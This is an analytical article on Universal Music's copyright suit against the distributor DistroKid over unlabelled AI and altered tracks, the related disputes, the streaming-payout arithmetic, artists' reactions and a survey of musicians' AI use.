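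According to *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026), Universal alleges that DistroKid infringed copyright by distributing unauthorised sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's recordings. DistroKid also allegedly kept sending some tracks to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. Universal further alleges deceptive practices, saying that DistroKid presents itself as an ally against AI slop while delivering large amounts of it. Universal says the case isn't about AI music that the uploader has clearly labelled.

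Universal lists 1,000 recordings and says it will find thousands more. Statutory damages for those 1,000 could range from $750,000 to $30 million, or reach $150 million if the court found the infringement wilful.

DistroKid asked the court to dismiss Universal's case on 4 December, the day of YouTube's announcement. It says Universal sued to "hobble" a competitor and, out of tens of millions of recordings, identified only five instances in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services hadn't flagged. It also says it has no reason to welcome bad actors, because it charges a flat fee and earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more.

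The argument about fees is only partly convincing. DistroKid charges a flat fee, so it doesn't profit from a customer's thousandth upload. But a flat fee is an especially good bargain for people who upload in bulk, and DistroKid profits from having them as customers.

DistroKid also argues that inflated streams benefit Universal more than any distributor, because Universal has roughly 35% of the market for recorded music. That is true only if the bots play Universal's songs. Fake plays of AI tracks reduce Universal's payout. If AI tracks have 2% of the streams in a $1,000,000 pool and Universal has 35% of the rest, Universal receives $343,000, compared with $350,000 if the AI tracks were excluded. DistroKid's better argument is that Universal's own distribution businesses, CD Baby, FUGA and Soundrop, would face the same objections.

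Universal can cite a quarterly report by the Streaming Integrity Initiative, which examined 1,551 AI tracks submitted to its charts in early 2026 and found that 75.8% had come through DistroKid, nearly twice DistroKid's claimed share of new music. But tracks submitted to charts may not resemble AI uploads in general.

Universal's reply to the motion is due on 15 January 2027, and DistroKid's next brief on 5 February. The court could decide much of the case without ruling on AI, since people can speed up a copyrighted recording without it. Universal and two other companies sued the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore for at least $500 million in 2024, but that case offers no guidance either, because it was settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms.

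DistroKid is also involved in Universal and Sony's lawsuit against Suno. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the two labels have asked a court to make DistroKid disclose data on AI uploads. The dispute was continuing in early December. If the data became public, it could show how many AI-generated tracks pass through a distributor. Diab declined to give the equivalent number for YouTube.

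The companies' interests overlap in other ways. Create Music Group bought a stake in DistroKid at the end of October. Create's chief executive, Jonathan Strauss, is one of the people Diab quotes in support of YouTube's approach.

### What musicians think and how they use AI

All the comments in Diab's post are favourable, as expected in a company's own announcement. The singer Daddy Yankee welcomes the voice tool because his voice represents "decades of work, sacrifice, and culture". His comment doesn't mention the payout rule.

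Other well-known artists have criticised AI more generally. In 2024, hundreds of them, including Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder, signed an open letter against uses of AI that infringe or devalue human work. NPR reports that SZA said in March 2026 she felt "at war" with AI, and that Lorde objected in July to a Spotify feature that uses AI to describe songs. Lorde asked for a way to opt out, which is closer to the choice YouTube's voice tool gives singers than to a ban.

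Musicians with smaller audiences have more to fear from a wrong classification. In *Tidal AI policy*, a discussion on a guitar-learning forum about Tidal's June rules, one member called the policy good news, but another replied that Tidal's software would decide whether artists got paid and expected any appeal process to favour the company. Two forum posts can't show what most musicians think, but the same worry applies to YouTube.

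A rule based on disclosure alone would do little about uploaders who treat the controversy as a joke, as at least one AI band does. On its website, The Velvet Sundown answers questions about whether its work is art or a loophole with "Either way, it streams beautifully." The day before Tidal announced its June policy, the band released a cover of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You", which 404 Media found on both Tidal and Spotify without an AI label.

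The best available figure on musicians' own use of AI comes from the distributor Ditto Music, which surveyed more than 5,000 independent artists and found that 47% used AI somewhere in their creative work. Houghton and Boles both take this figure from PCMag, and neither explains how Ditto found its respondents. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But if most respondents were Ditto's own customers, or people interested enough in AI to answer, the true figure for independent musicians could be well above or below 47%.

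"Somewhere" is also broad enough to cover a songwriter who asks a chatbot for a rhyme, a producer who uses automated mastering and someone who generates an entire track. The survey therefore doesn't show how many musicians YouTube's payout rule will affect. But a stricter rule that denied payment for any song made with AI could exclude work by nearly half of the artists Ditto surveyed.
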